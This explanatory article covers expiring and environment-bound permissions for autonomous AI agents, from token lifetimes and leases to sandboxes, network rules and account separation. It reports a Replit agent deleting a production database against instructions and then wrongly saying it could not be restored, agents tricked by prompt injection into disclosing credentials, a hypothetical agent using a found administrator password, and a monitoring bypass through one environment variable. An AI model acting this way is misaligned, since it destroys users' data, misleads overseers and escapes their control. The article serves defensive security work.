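# Time-limited and environment-limited permissions for autonomous AI agents

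## What are time-limited and environment-limited permissions, and what are they meant to prevent?

An autonomous AI agent pursues a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as files, command shells and web services. It needs permissions to do anything useful, and its operators can limit those permissions by time and environment. A time-limited permission expires automatically at a set time or when the task ends. An environment-limited permission works only in a named setting, such as a test server or the developer's own laboratory. Both limits are meant to cap the damage when an agent does something its operators did not want, but they do not make the agent better behaved. It might do such a thing because an attacker has taken it over or because it went wrong on its own.

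Ordinary computing has had limits like these for decades, but they are awkward to apply to agents. A conventional program makes the calls its programmer wrote. By contrast, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's users typically state a goal, and the agent selects the operations as it gathers information. Two routes to the same goal can touch different data and services, so permission for one may not cover the other.

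### How a tool call works

The language model at the core of an agent only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how software around the model, called the host, turns that text into action. The host gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result, which can change what the model does next. The review cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

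A coding agent might be asked to fix a bug and publish the fix to a test server. Its operator has given it read access to one code repository, which lasts from task to task, and a publishing token for the test server that expires after one hour. The agent reads the code, writes a patch in its own scratch copy, runs the tests and calls the publishing tool. The host attaches the token to that call, and the test server checks the token and accepts or refuses the new code.

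A grant is a recorded decision that a named agent may take specified actions on specified resources. A credential is the data, such as a password or key, that the agent presents to prove it holds the grant. A token is a credential issued for one session or task, usually with an expiry time written into it.

A static API key is a secret string that gives access to an account with a web service. It works for anyone who has it, and Surapani and colleagues note that the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one application act on a user's behalf in another. Its tokens are more limited because each has a lifetime and a scope, but a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify who the agent may email or for what task.

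Having a tool is also different from having permission to use it. The coding agent's publishing tool might be able to send code to any server the company owns. If the agent has a token only for the test server, its calls to the other servers fail.

### When a permission ends, and where it holds

The repository access in the example is a standing permission, a grant that stays valid between tasks until someone removes it. The publishing token is an expiring grant, which ends automatically at a set time, after a set number of uses, or when its task ends. An agent that still needs access after that needs a renewal, which is a new grant from a person or an automatic process. An operator can end the grant early through revocation.

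Standing permissions tend to pile up because nobody removes them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "lingering authority" for a permission given to an agent for one subtask that remains valid after the subtask ends. One system it covers, PORTICO, issues time-limited tokens and withdraws each one as soon as its subtask is complete.

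An environment restriction makes a grant work only from, or only on, a named set of machines, networks or data. The publishing token, for example, works only on the test server. If the operator also makes it work only from the agent's own machine, a thief who copies it to another computer cannot use it there. A sandbox restricts the agent itself by running it in an isolated computing environment from which it should reach only what its operators have allowed. *RSIGym* (2026), a research platform where agents try to improve AI systems, ties permissions to each run's key and checks them on every service call. One permission controls whether the agent's sandboxes can reach the internet, so a researcher can turn an online experiment into an offline one by changing only the permissions.

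Both limits can also apply to the decision about whether anyone may run the agent at all. A lab-only deployment right permits running an agent only inside the developer's test or research environment. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt agents, treats deployment as a separate decision. It requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and internal policy, and an accountable person's acceptance of the remaining risk. Meeting one of these requirements does not establish the others. The decision sets which accounts, data and tools the agent may use, which counterparties it may deal with, how long its mandate lasts, and what would end it early.

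| | Limited in time | Limited in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single credential | The publishing token expires after an hour | The publishing token works only on the test server |
| The right to deploy the agent | A company may run the agent for three months and must then decide again | The developer may run the agent in its laboratory and nowhere else |

An agent needs limits both on when and where it may run and on the credentials it holds, because neither kind makes up for the absence of the other. An agent that may run only in the laboratory can still do harm outside it if someone has left it a key to an outside service. Similarly, giving an agent a token that expires after an hour does not help if the agent should not be running at all.

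Another reason to limit where an agent is deployed is that test results are evidence of how it behaves under the test conditions, not necessarily elsewhere. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point against fixed permissions, which stay the same even though the environment can move outside the conditions under which the developers evaluated the agent. Allowing an agent to run only in a lab at least keeps it close to the conditions where the evidence applies.

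### Compromised agents and misbehaving agents

A compromised agent is one whose instructions or credentials an attacker controls. An attacker can gain this control by stealing a key or through prompt injection, in which text planted in material the agent reads makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In the example, a stranger could add a line to the bug report telling whoever fixes the bug to publish the file of database passwords as well. The agent has to read the bug report to do its job, so the stranger doesn't need to break into anything.

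A misbehaving agent exceeds its instructions without any outside attacker. For example, the same coding agent might learn that a setting on the test server is making its fix fail, find an administrator's password in the repository, and use the password to change the setting.

Time and environment limits help more against a stolen token than against a misbehaving agent. An attacker who has copied a token can use it from somewhere else until it expires, so it helps to make the token short-lived and tie it to the agent's own machine. A misbehaving agent will often act in the middle of its task, on its own machine, with a token that is still valid, so the important protection there is limiting what the token can access.

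*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that a rule in a prompt depends on the agent to enforce it against itself. If an operator tells the coding agent to publish only to the test server and to stop after an hour, the agent may not apply those limits once an attacker's text has misled it or it has decided that an exception is justified. The test server checks the expiry time in separate software, so the model's conclusions can't affect that check.

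Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons or evades. The paper's threat model covers both compromised and misaligned agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning, so it allows for an agent that misunderstands the task, follows an injected instruction or attempts arbitrary actions. None of this requires believing that models are malicious. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable, so they treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal that other software must approve.

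The argument is sound, I think most engineers would agree, only under some conditions that are easy to forget.

The software that intercepts the calls has to work, and the policy it applies has to match what the user wants, because the guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Somebody other than the agent also has to set the limits, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) stresses. That paper suggests letting a coding agent write patches but requiring independent review before anyone merges a security-sensitive change.

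Noyan's principle also depends on the credential being absent from everything the agent can access. Nobody granted the coding agent the administrator's password, but the agent obtained it through its read access to the repository.

Permitted actions can also combine to produce a forbidden result. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls for narrow, time-bounded and revocable permissions enforced by operating-system and network controls, but it considers checks on single actions insufficient because they can miss such combinations. The coding agent is allowed to read the repository and publish to the test server. If it publishes the whole repository there and outsiders can read the server, it leaks the company's code even though a simple check would allow each call.

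### Where the ideas come from

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They mainly wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle doesn't mention time, but a privilege needed for a job stops being necessary when the job ends, so a permission that lasts only as long as the task applies least privilege to time. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to check every access for authority. They were wary of systems that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in between. The same concern applies to a server that accepts a token without checking whether the grant still stands.

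Environment restrictions go back to what Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called confinement. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing a file into the owner's directory. Less obviously, the program could encode data in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that another program could decode the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like the last one, which are not intended for communication, covert channels.

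Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead to confine every program it calls that the customer does not trust, and to control what goes into the remaining channels. Where that is too burdensome, the customer can accept a limit on how much information a covert channel can carry. Total isolation is impractical for the coding agent too, because it could not publish its fix.

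Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on how a program is run, not part of the program itself. The same agent can therefore be confined in a laboratory and unconfined elsewhere. He required a confined program to have no memory between calls, because otherwise it could collect data on one run and leak it on the next. An agent that keeps notes between tasks does not meet this requirement.

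The term "confused deputy" comes from a story that Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and described as "nearly true". At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could update a file of usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing information.

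The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until its programmers added the licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and had no way to separate them when it opened a file. He proposed using capabilities. A capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket", is a single object that both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it.

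An agent reading a bug report is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, with the added difficulty that its user's instructions and a stranger's writing both reach it as text. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem. Hardy's story also shows a limit of expiry dates. The compiler overwrote the billing file during an ordinary compile, so a permission that expired when the compile ended would not have prevented the loss, but a permission to write only to the statistics file would have.

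### The case for task-length permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends that only some permissions expire. For routine work that is easy to reverse, agents could hold standing permissions based on verifiable attributes, such as membership of an organisation, a safety certificate or a high enough reputation score. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, agents would get access only when a task requires it, only for as long as that task lasts and, where appropriate, only after a human or a third party approves.

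Their reason is the confused deputy problem. A compromised agent holds valid credentials, so it will pass credential checks, and the remaining way to limit the damage is to restrict the permissions it holds at any moment. Surapani and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance which tools an agent's task will require, so an operator who grants permissions beforehand will grant broad ones.

By this standard, the coding agent's arrangement looks roughly right, with standing access for reading and an hour at a time for publishing, but that depends on the repository. Read access to a company's private source code could do more lasting harm than publishing a bad patch to a test server, because an operator can roll back the patch but can't undo a leak.

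Tomašev and colleagues extend the argument to delegation, where an agent passes part of its task and permissions to another agent or service. The delegating agent should hand over only the permissions the subtask requires, so that a takeover at the edge of the network does not spread. For example, a coding agent that delegates test runs to a second agent would not share its publishing token. They sketch a token that grants read-only access to one folder, which each agent down the chain can restrict further. They also want the system to revoke permissions automatically across the whole chain when an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour.

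The paper reports no experiment on any of this. Its reliance on reputation looks like its weak point, because a reputation records past conduct and prompt injection works even on agents with spotless records. Tomašev and colleagues concede that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

The case for task-length permissions is stronger for compromised agents than for misbehaving ones. These permissions remove the access a misbehaving agent would have kept from earlier tasks, but leave it all the access its current task requires. It is hard to judge from the outside how much this matters in practice, because little is documented about how organisations manage agents' permissions today. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes permission frameworks made for AI as "relatively nascent" and proposes that researchers start by documenting current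 practice, including workarounds.

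## How does an expiry date limit damage, and how long should a permission last?

An expiry date ends a permission even if nobody has noticed a problem. Its value depends on how much an agent or a thief can do before then, and on how hard it is to renew the permission.

### The life of an expiring credential

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture published by the network company Cloudflare, describes the whole life cycle of credentials that last as long as one task. The coding agent's publishing token can serve as the example.

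The request comes before the agent starts work. Someone at the company has written a template for bug-fix tasks that allows publishing to the test server for up to an hour. When an engineer assigns the bug, the software that launches the agent requests a grant based on that template.

An access engine then runs a policy check. It compares the template with what the engineer may do, what this agent service may do and what the test server's owner allows, and it grants only what all of them permit. An engineer who has no right to publish therefore can't publish through an agent. Anything beyond the granted permissions requires a newly authorised task.

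Before issuing a token, a service must verify that the request comes from the company's own software. Surapani and colleagues call this the bootstrap paradox, because the agent needs a credential to get its first credential. Their solution is to give the running software an identity credential that proves only what the software is, and to issue the authority to act separately, after the policy check.

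The token then lists the agent, the engineer, the task, the expiry time and the server that should accept it, called the token's audience. Listing the audience lets other servers refuse the token if a service that receives it tries to use it on them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) report in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard, that many deployments have found audience restrictions "prohibitively cumbersome".

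Silverlock's design checks every action, including details such as the recipient, against the task before the action goes out. Approval of one action doesn't carry over to the next.

The server starts refusing the token when it expires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that a delegated permission must not outlast the one it came from. If the coding agent has 20 minutes left and passes its publishing right to a helper, the helper gets 20 minutes at most.

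An agent that needs more time must renew its permission. If the system renews it without a real check, the agent in effect has a standing permission. In Silverlock's design, each renewal repeats the check against the original ceiling, and it cannot restore a withdrawn permission or extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime. The *Five-Plane* design builds long-lived authority out of repeated short grants and logs each renewal.

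A2A and ACP, two protocols that agents use to communicate with one another, do not require short-lived tokens, so whoever deploys the agent decides how long a token lasts. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) reports that A2A sets no strict expiry for tokens used in sensitive operations. ACP recommends short-lived tokens but leaves enforcement optional, according to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025).

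### Leases, the older version of the idea

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, used expiring rights to keep workstations from using stale copies of shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy became stale if another machine changed the original. The server therefore sent each file with a lease, which barred anyone from changing the file without the workstation's approval for a set term, such as ten seconds. After that, the workstation had to renew the lease before using its copy.

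Expiry helps when something breaks. If a workstation crashes while holding a lease, the server can't get its approval for a change, so it waits out the ten seconds and then allows the change. The right ends without any message having to arrive, which also makes expiry attractive for agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) makes this connection and notes that credentials needing regular renewal limit how long an agent keeps its authority after its controller is lost.

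The analogy doesn't cover stolen tokens, though. Gray and Cheriton designed leases to cope with crashes and lost messages, and they excluded Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or even maliciously. Their workstation checks its own lease and stops when the term ends. A thief won't stop using a token when it expires, so the server that receives the token has to check the expiry time itself.

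Expiry can also fail if a clock is wrong. A workstation with a slow clock would keep using a lease that had already expired on the server. With tokens, the danger is a slow clock on the receiving server, which would keep accepting tokens after they expired.

### Sixty minutes against five

If a token lasts L minutes and its holder can take at most r actions a minute, the holder can take at most rL actions before the token expires. For example, at a hypothetical rate of 30 actions a minute, a 60-minute publishing token allows up to 1,800 actions and a 5-minute token allows up to 150.

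If a thief is equally likely to get the token at any moment in its lifetime L, the average time left is L/2, enough for 900 actions with the longer token and 75 with the shorter one.

Defenders may also revoke the token before it expires. If they revoke it at time D after the theft, the token is exposed for D or the time left before expiry, whichever is shorter. For a token with lifetime L, the average exposure over random moments of theft is D − D²/(2L) when D is shorter than L, and L/2 otherwise. With D at 20 minutes, a 60-minute token is exposed for an average of about 16.7 minutes.

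| Actions available at 30 a minute (illustrative) | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum in one window | 1,800 | 150 |
| Average after a random theft, no revocation | 900 | 75 |
| Average after a random theft, revoked in 20 minutes | 500 | 75 |
| Average after a random theft, revoked in 2 minutes | 59 | 48 |
| Thief can renew, revoked in 20 minutes | 600 | 600 |

Shortening the lifetime makes a large difference when defenders are slow but very little when they are fast. Assuming that the theft happens at a random moment also favors the defenders, because a thief with access to the agent's machine can wait for a fresh token and get the full lifetime L.

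The last row of the table shows the effect of unattended renewal. A thief who has copied only the publishing token gains nothing from renewals, because the new tokens go to the real agent. But OAuth systems often issue a second credential, a refresh token, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who also has the refresh token, or has taken over the agent, can get a new access token after each expiry. The exposure is then D, whatever L is. If nobody notices for a day, the thief can take 43,200 actions with either token.

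A maximum task lifetime restores a limit. If software renews a 5-minute token automatically but the task must end after 60 minutes, the total is again 1,800 actions, the same as with one hour-long token. The shorter token, however, gives the issuer eleven chances to refuse renewal. The important interval is therefore the time until the next check that could end in refusal. This also matters for misbehaving agents, since a capable agent may seek a renewal for itself.

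### The cost of short lifetimes

Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. Gray and Cheriton derived a formula for leases that workstations renew only when they need a file. If N workstations each read R times a second, and a lease lasts t seconds after allowing for delays and clock differences, the server handles 2NR/(1 + Rt) renewal messages a second. The 2 counts the request and reply in each renewal, and 1 + Rt counts the read that prompted the renewal plus the reads expected during the term.

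In a model based on file-access data from the V operating system, a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about 10% of what a check on every read would cause. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The data came from a short trace of one machine, and the model ignored queueing.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for agents. If an agent making 30 calls a minute had to consult the issuer before each call, the two would exchange 3,600 messages an hour. A ten-second token reduces that to 600, a 5-minute token to about 24 and a 60-minute token to 2. With 5-minute tokens, a thousand agents would generate fewer than seven messages a second. Issuing load is therefore a poor reason to choose an hour over five minutes, but it is a real reason to avoid tokens that last only a few seconds.

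Outages are a better reason to use longer-lived tokens. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, every working agent with a 5-minute token stops. If tokens last 60 minutes and expire at evenly spread times, only about one agent in six stops.

Human attention is limited, and if a person has to approve each renewal, a 5-minute token requires a decision every five minutes for a single agent. Silverlock warns that asking people to approve every step leads to fatigue and "reflexive clicking", and reflexive approval is little better than unattended renewal.

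The timing of renewals also matters. Gray and Cheriton observed that a workstation can avoid waiting by renewing a lease before it runs out, but an idle workstation will then keep renewing leases on files it isn't using. An agent that renews on a timer has the same fault, because its permission stays valid while the agent does nothing.

### Tokens that only work with a key

An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. DPoP, the standard by Fett and colleagues, ties a token to a cryptographic key.

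The client, here the software that runs the agent, creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can share the public one with anybody. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the issuer links the token to the matching public key. For every later call, the client signs a new proof containing the type and web address of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving server verifies the signature against the linked public key and checks that the other details match.

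A thief with only the token can't produce the signature. A captured proof isn't much use either, because it works only for the same address and type of request, and servers should accept it only briefly, preferably for seconds or minutes. Key binding therefore protects against simple copying better than any expiry date, since it cuts the exposure to almost nothing whatever L is.

The protection fails if the attacker controls the client. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker running code on the client can have requests signed while it is online, even if the private key can't leave the machine. The attacker can also prepare proofs dated in the future to use elsewhere. Their example is a bank employee who generates proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls.

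Servers can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that they recently issued. If they don't, the standard recommends short-lived access tokens, since nobody can prepare a proof for a token that doesn't exist yet. Expiry is therefore still useful when tokens are bound to keys.

An attacker who misleads the coding agent through prompt injection doesn't need the key, because the host will sign whatever call the agent makes. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, treats key binding as stronger authentication and relies on separate controls to decide whether an action is allowed. Silverlock adds that a DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request or the arguments of a tool call, so the proof for a publishing call doesn't cover the code that the agent publishes.

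### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies run on their websites, to copy data from those companies' customer records. Salesloft, a sales software company, owned Drift, and customers had connected the chatbot to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores client and sales records.

Salesloft said that the intruders first got into its account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) stresses that Salesloft stored these tokens. A customer could therefore lose data through a supplier's cloud even if it had secured its own Salesforce account well.

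*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, dates the theft of Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The report gives no count of victims, but Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations.

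In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate their existing tokens. The notice didn't mention that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025).

For the earliest victims, D was about twelve days. The Hacker News reports that the thieves had also taken refresh tokens, so shorter-lived access tokens alone would have helped little. A connection that expired every week unless the customer reapproved it would have cut some of the thieves off sooner, but hundreds of companies would have had to review their connections carefully each week. Key binding would have made copied tokens useless on their own, provided the private keys were not stored in the same cloud environment.

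Revoking the tokens didn't end the risk either, because the thieves searched the stolen records for other secrets with their own lifetimes, including Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google advised customers to replace any secrets they found in the data and to set session timeouts in Salesforce.

One limit did work. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email integration, and on 9 August they used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the tokens could open only accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read other accounts at the same companies.

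The case is good evidence about the risk of storing renewable tokens in bulk. No one had to trick the chatbot, and the breach would have gone much the same way if Drift had contained no AI.

### Agents that hand over their credentials

An agent may also give its token away. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by Okta, which sells identity and access software. The testers gave credentials to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run on various language models, and then tried to extract them.

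One attack took almost no effort. Kirk and Daly set up a website for an invented pie business and told the agent to complete the site's inquiry form. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety restrictions. It entered its entire credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token, in the email field.

Models with safety training did better, but not reliably. Anthropic's Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, and one agent refused to write code that would have exposed the credentials it held. In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took orders through an account on Telegram, a messaging service, and the testers assumed an attacker had taken over the account. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve an OAuth token but, for safety, not to show it in the chat. The agent agreed and displayed the token in a terminal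 window. The attacker then reset the agent, which wiped its memory of the exchange. When the attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop, the agent sent one that showed the token.

In a further test, an agent disclosed the refresh token for a Gmail account and immediately warned that somebody should revoke it.

Okta has a commercial interest in these results, and Kirk and Daly describe selected cases without saying how often each attack worked. Still, the tests show that such disclosures happen, which is reason enough to plan for them. If the pie shop's form field had held only 5-minute tokens, whoever ran the site would have had at most five minutes to use them. A password or static key works until somebody changes it, and a refresh token can be used to keep getting new access tokens.

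Okta recommends avoiding long-lived tokens, but a more direct remedy is to keep the credential where the agent can't read it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a credential wallet, a separate process that presents the credential on the agent's behalf. The wallet gives the same message for every refusal so that nobody can learn its rules by probing it. According to the paper, this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. An attacker who controls the agent can't copy the credential but can still ask the wallet to use it.

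### Limits by clock, task, use and action

An expiry time is the easiest limit to enforce, because any server can compare two times without storing anything. But it often doesn't match how long the work takes. If an agent needs 10 minutes to fix a bug, an hour-long token leaves 50 minutes of unnecessary access, and if the fix takes 70 minutes, the agent loses access before it has finished.

Ending a permission when the task ends solves both problems, provided that something reliable reports when the task is over. The agent is a poor choice for this because it could keep its access by never finishing, which is one reason to set a maximum lifetime as well. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth scopes don't express task completion or a limit on the number of calls, so an operator has to build either one separately.

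A limit on uses holds however fast the agent works, so a token good for three publishing calls allows only three. But every server that accepts the token has to share the same running count. Fett and colleagues raise this problem for single-use proofs, which may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no records. Counting calls can also understate the harm. One of the queries that Google published from the Drift theft could return up to 10,000 customer support cases.

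The narrowest permission covers a single action, such as publishing one exact patch to the test server. Once the agent has used it, a thief can't reuse it. An agent making 30 calls a minute would need 30 of these permissions a minute. Only software can make decisions that fast, so people can approve only the few actions that would be hard to undo.

These differences matter most when an agent misuses a valid credential. The exposure calculation assumes that harm builds up over time, as it does when a thief copies a database. But a misbehaving agent can wipe the test server with one permitted call, and cutting the credential's lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 still leaves time for 150 actions. A limit on single actions can stop that call, but only if the person or system approving it can recognise it as harmful.

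For the bug fix, a sensible publishing token would be key-bound and last five minutes. The host would renew it only when the agent needs it, for no more than an hour in total. The agent should be unable to read the token or anything used to renew it. Wiping the server should require a separate approval, because no lifetime is short enough to make that safe.

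## How is a permission tied to one environment?

An expiry date doesn't control where a permission works. The publishing token in the bug-fix example could last only five minutes and still do serious harm if it also worked in production, the systems real customers use. To keep the agent in the test environment, the company can restrict the agent's machine, the network around it, the accounts and data it can use, and the credentials it presents.

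*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. It treats sandboxes, file restrictions and network rules as a backup for when monitoring fails, because these controls limit what an agent can reach even if it goes beyond its instructions.

### Isolating the agent's machine

When an agent runs a shell command, the operating system gives the command the rights of the account that started it. On an engineer's laptop, those rights usually cover the engineer's files and saved passwords. A sandbox removes that access by giving the agent a separate set of files and processes.

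A container is a sandbox built from the ordinary operating system. Programs inside it can see only what the kernel, the core of the operating system, exposes to them. But they share that kernel with everything else on the machine, so an agent can escape through a flaw in it. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines. To escape, an agent would normally need a flaw in the hypervisor, which tends to offer fewer ways to break out.

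Both also depend on how they are configured. A container protects very little if somebody attaches the engineer's home folder to it. For the bug fix, the company could start a fresh virtual machine containing only a scratch copy of the repository, then delete the machine afterwards. That would nearly satisfy Lampson's requirement that a confined program have no memory between runs, as long as the agent keeps no notes elsewhere.

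A sandbox doesn't protect its own contents, so the agent can still read any password in the repository. The sandbox also needs some openings, because the agent has to call the host to publish its patch and may need a package proxy, a server that downloads software libraries for machines without internet access. Charnock and colleagues recommend testing whether an agent that takes over one of these supporting services can reach the internet from there. They also suggest telling capable models to try to escape from production sandboxes, and measuring how long a successful escape goes undetected.

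### Rules on which addresses the agent can reach

A network rule lists the addresses a virtual machine may contact and blocks the rest. A firewall or proxy outside the machine should enforce the rule, because an agent with administrator rights inside the machine could rewrite a rule stored there.

The list for the bug fix can be very short. The host, which runs outside the virtual machine, calls the language model and attaches the publishing token, so the virtual machine only needs to reach the host and the package proxy. Neither the virtual machine nor the host can contact production. If the agent follows an instruction in the bug report to send the password file to a stranger's website, the connection fails.

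However, the rule lets the agent contact any address on the list for any purpose. If the agent can reach a public bug tracker to read reports, it may also be able to post passwords there in a comment. A long list of approved websites will include many that accept comments or uploads, and any of these can be used to send data out.

A company can also limit how fast data can leave the environment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which assesses the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would tamper with an organisation's systems, lists caps on outgoing bandwidth among the protections for model weights. The weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, take up several terabytes. At a hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take about eleven and a half days, which gives staff time to notice. Copying a ten-kilobyte password file would take a hundredth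 of a second, so a bandwidth cap is almost useless for protecting passwords.

Mistakes in network rules are easy to miss because everything keeps working. Anthropic runs automated tests to catch them where appropriate. For example, if two machines shouldn't be able to exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't.

### Separate accounts and data for test and production

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, which offers tools for building software with AI, deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI. Lemkin was using the agent for what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. It deleted the data despite clear instructions and without asking for confirmation, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

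Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and that this "should never be possible", in a post reproduced by NDTV. The reports describe no attacker, so it looks like the agent itself misbehaved and its development work gave it a route to live data. A shorter-lived credential would probably not have helped, because the agent was still working when it deleted the data.

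The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He did recover the data, although accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually, but he wrote on 18 July, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". The agent was wrong that the database couldn't be restored, which is a good reason to keep backups that an agent can't delete and to check them without relying on what the agent reports.

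Masad said that Replit had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases over the weekend "to prevent this categorically". He also said that staging environments, which are rehearsal copies of production, were on the way, according to The Stack. Fortune reported that Replit was also developing a planning-only mode, which would let users work with the agent without risking live code.

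According to Digital Watch, each new Replit app starts with a clean production database, and changes go to a separate development database. A developer must then move them into production manually. Replit also planned to let the agent help with these moves, which would bring it close to live data again. The protection would then depend on what the agent could do during a move and how carefully the developer checked it.

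The production database enforces this kind of separation through its own login check. If the agent has no account there and doesn't have anyone else's password, it can't delete the database's contents. The arrangement depends on staff keeping passwords and data apart.

For the bug fix, the company would give the test server its own accounts and keys, and fill it with invented customer records. Mistakes could still undo this separation. Someone might copy real customer records to the test server to make the tests more realistic, and the agent could then leak them without accessing production. Someone might also leave a production password in the repository, where the agent can read it.

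Even without such mistakes, the agent's code may reach production through the company's normal release process. The agent needs no production permission for this, because staff release the code themselves. Someone therefore has to review it before release. Anthropic requires human review before code enters its shared codebases, and a Claude model also checks the changes but can't block them.

### Credentials that work only under certain conditions

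A service can also check the circumstances of a request before it accepts a credential. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, explains how customers can set this up for agents. The customer first sets the maximum permissions the agent's role can have. For each task, the agent then gets temporary credentials that have narrower permissions and last 15 to 60 minutes.

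The customer can then add conditions on how the credential is used. These can require requests to come from an approved private network, and to target an approved region (a geographical group of Amazon data centres) or a resource with a particular tag. They can also restrict the hours of use.

A region condition doesn't separate test from production if both are in the same region. A tag condition can separate them, but anyone who can edit the tags can change which servers it covers. If the coding agent can tag servers, it can mark a production server as available to agents. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar weakness that an outside evaluator found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the system it runs on, caused the monitoring system to misclassify an agent's traffic and made monitoring much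 less likely. An agent shouldn't be able to edit the information used to restrict or monitor it.

AWS recommends the maximum on each role partly because it still applies if somebody changes the agent's other permissions. AWS also warns against expanding an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access error, because people might never remove the added permissions. This is a vendor's advice about its own products and includes no test results.

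Anthropic protects its most sensitive resources by rejecting requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This is meant to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. A similar rule for the Drift tokens would have forced the Salesloft thieves to work from inside Drift's cloud. They had already broken into it, so the rule would have made the theft harder but might not have prevented it.

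A stricter condition is attestation, in which the machine must prove what software it is running. As the machine starts, a security chip records fingerprints of the software being loaded and signs the record with a key that stays in the chip. The credential issuer compares the fingerprints with an approved list and issues a credential only if they match.

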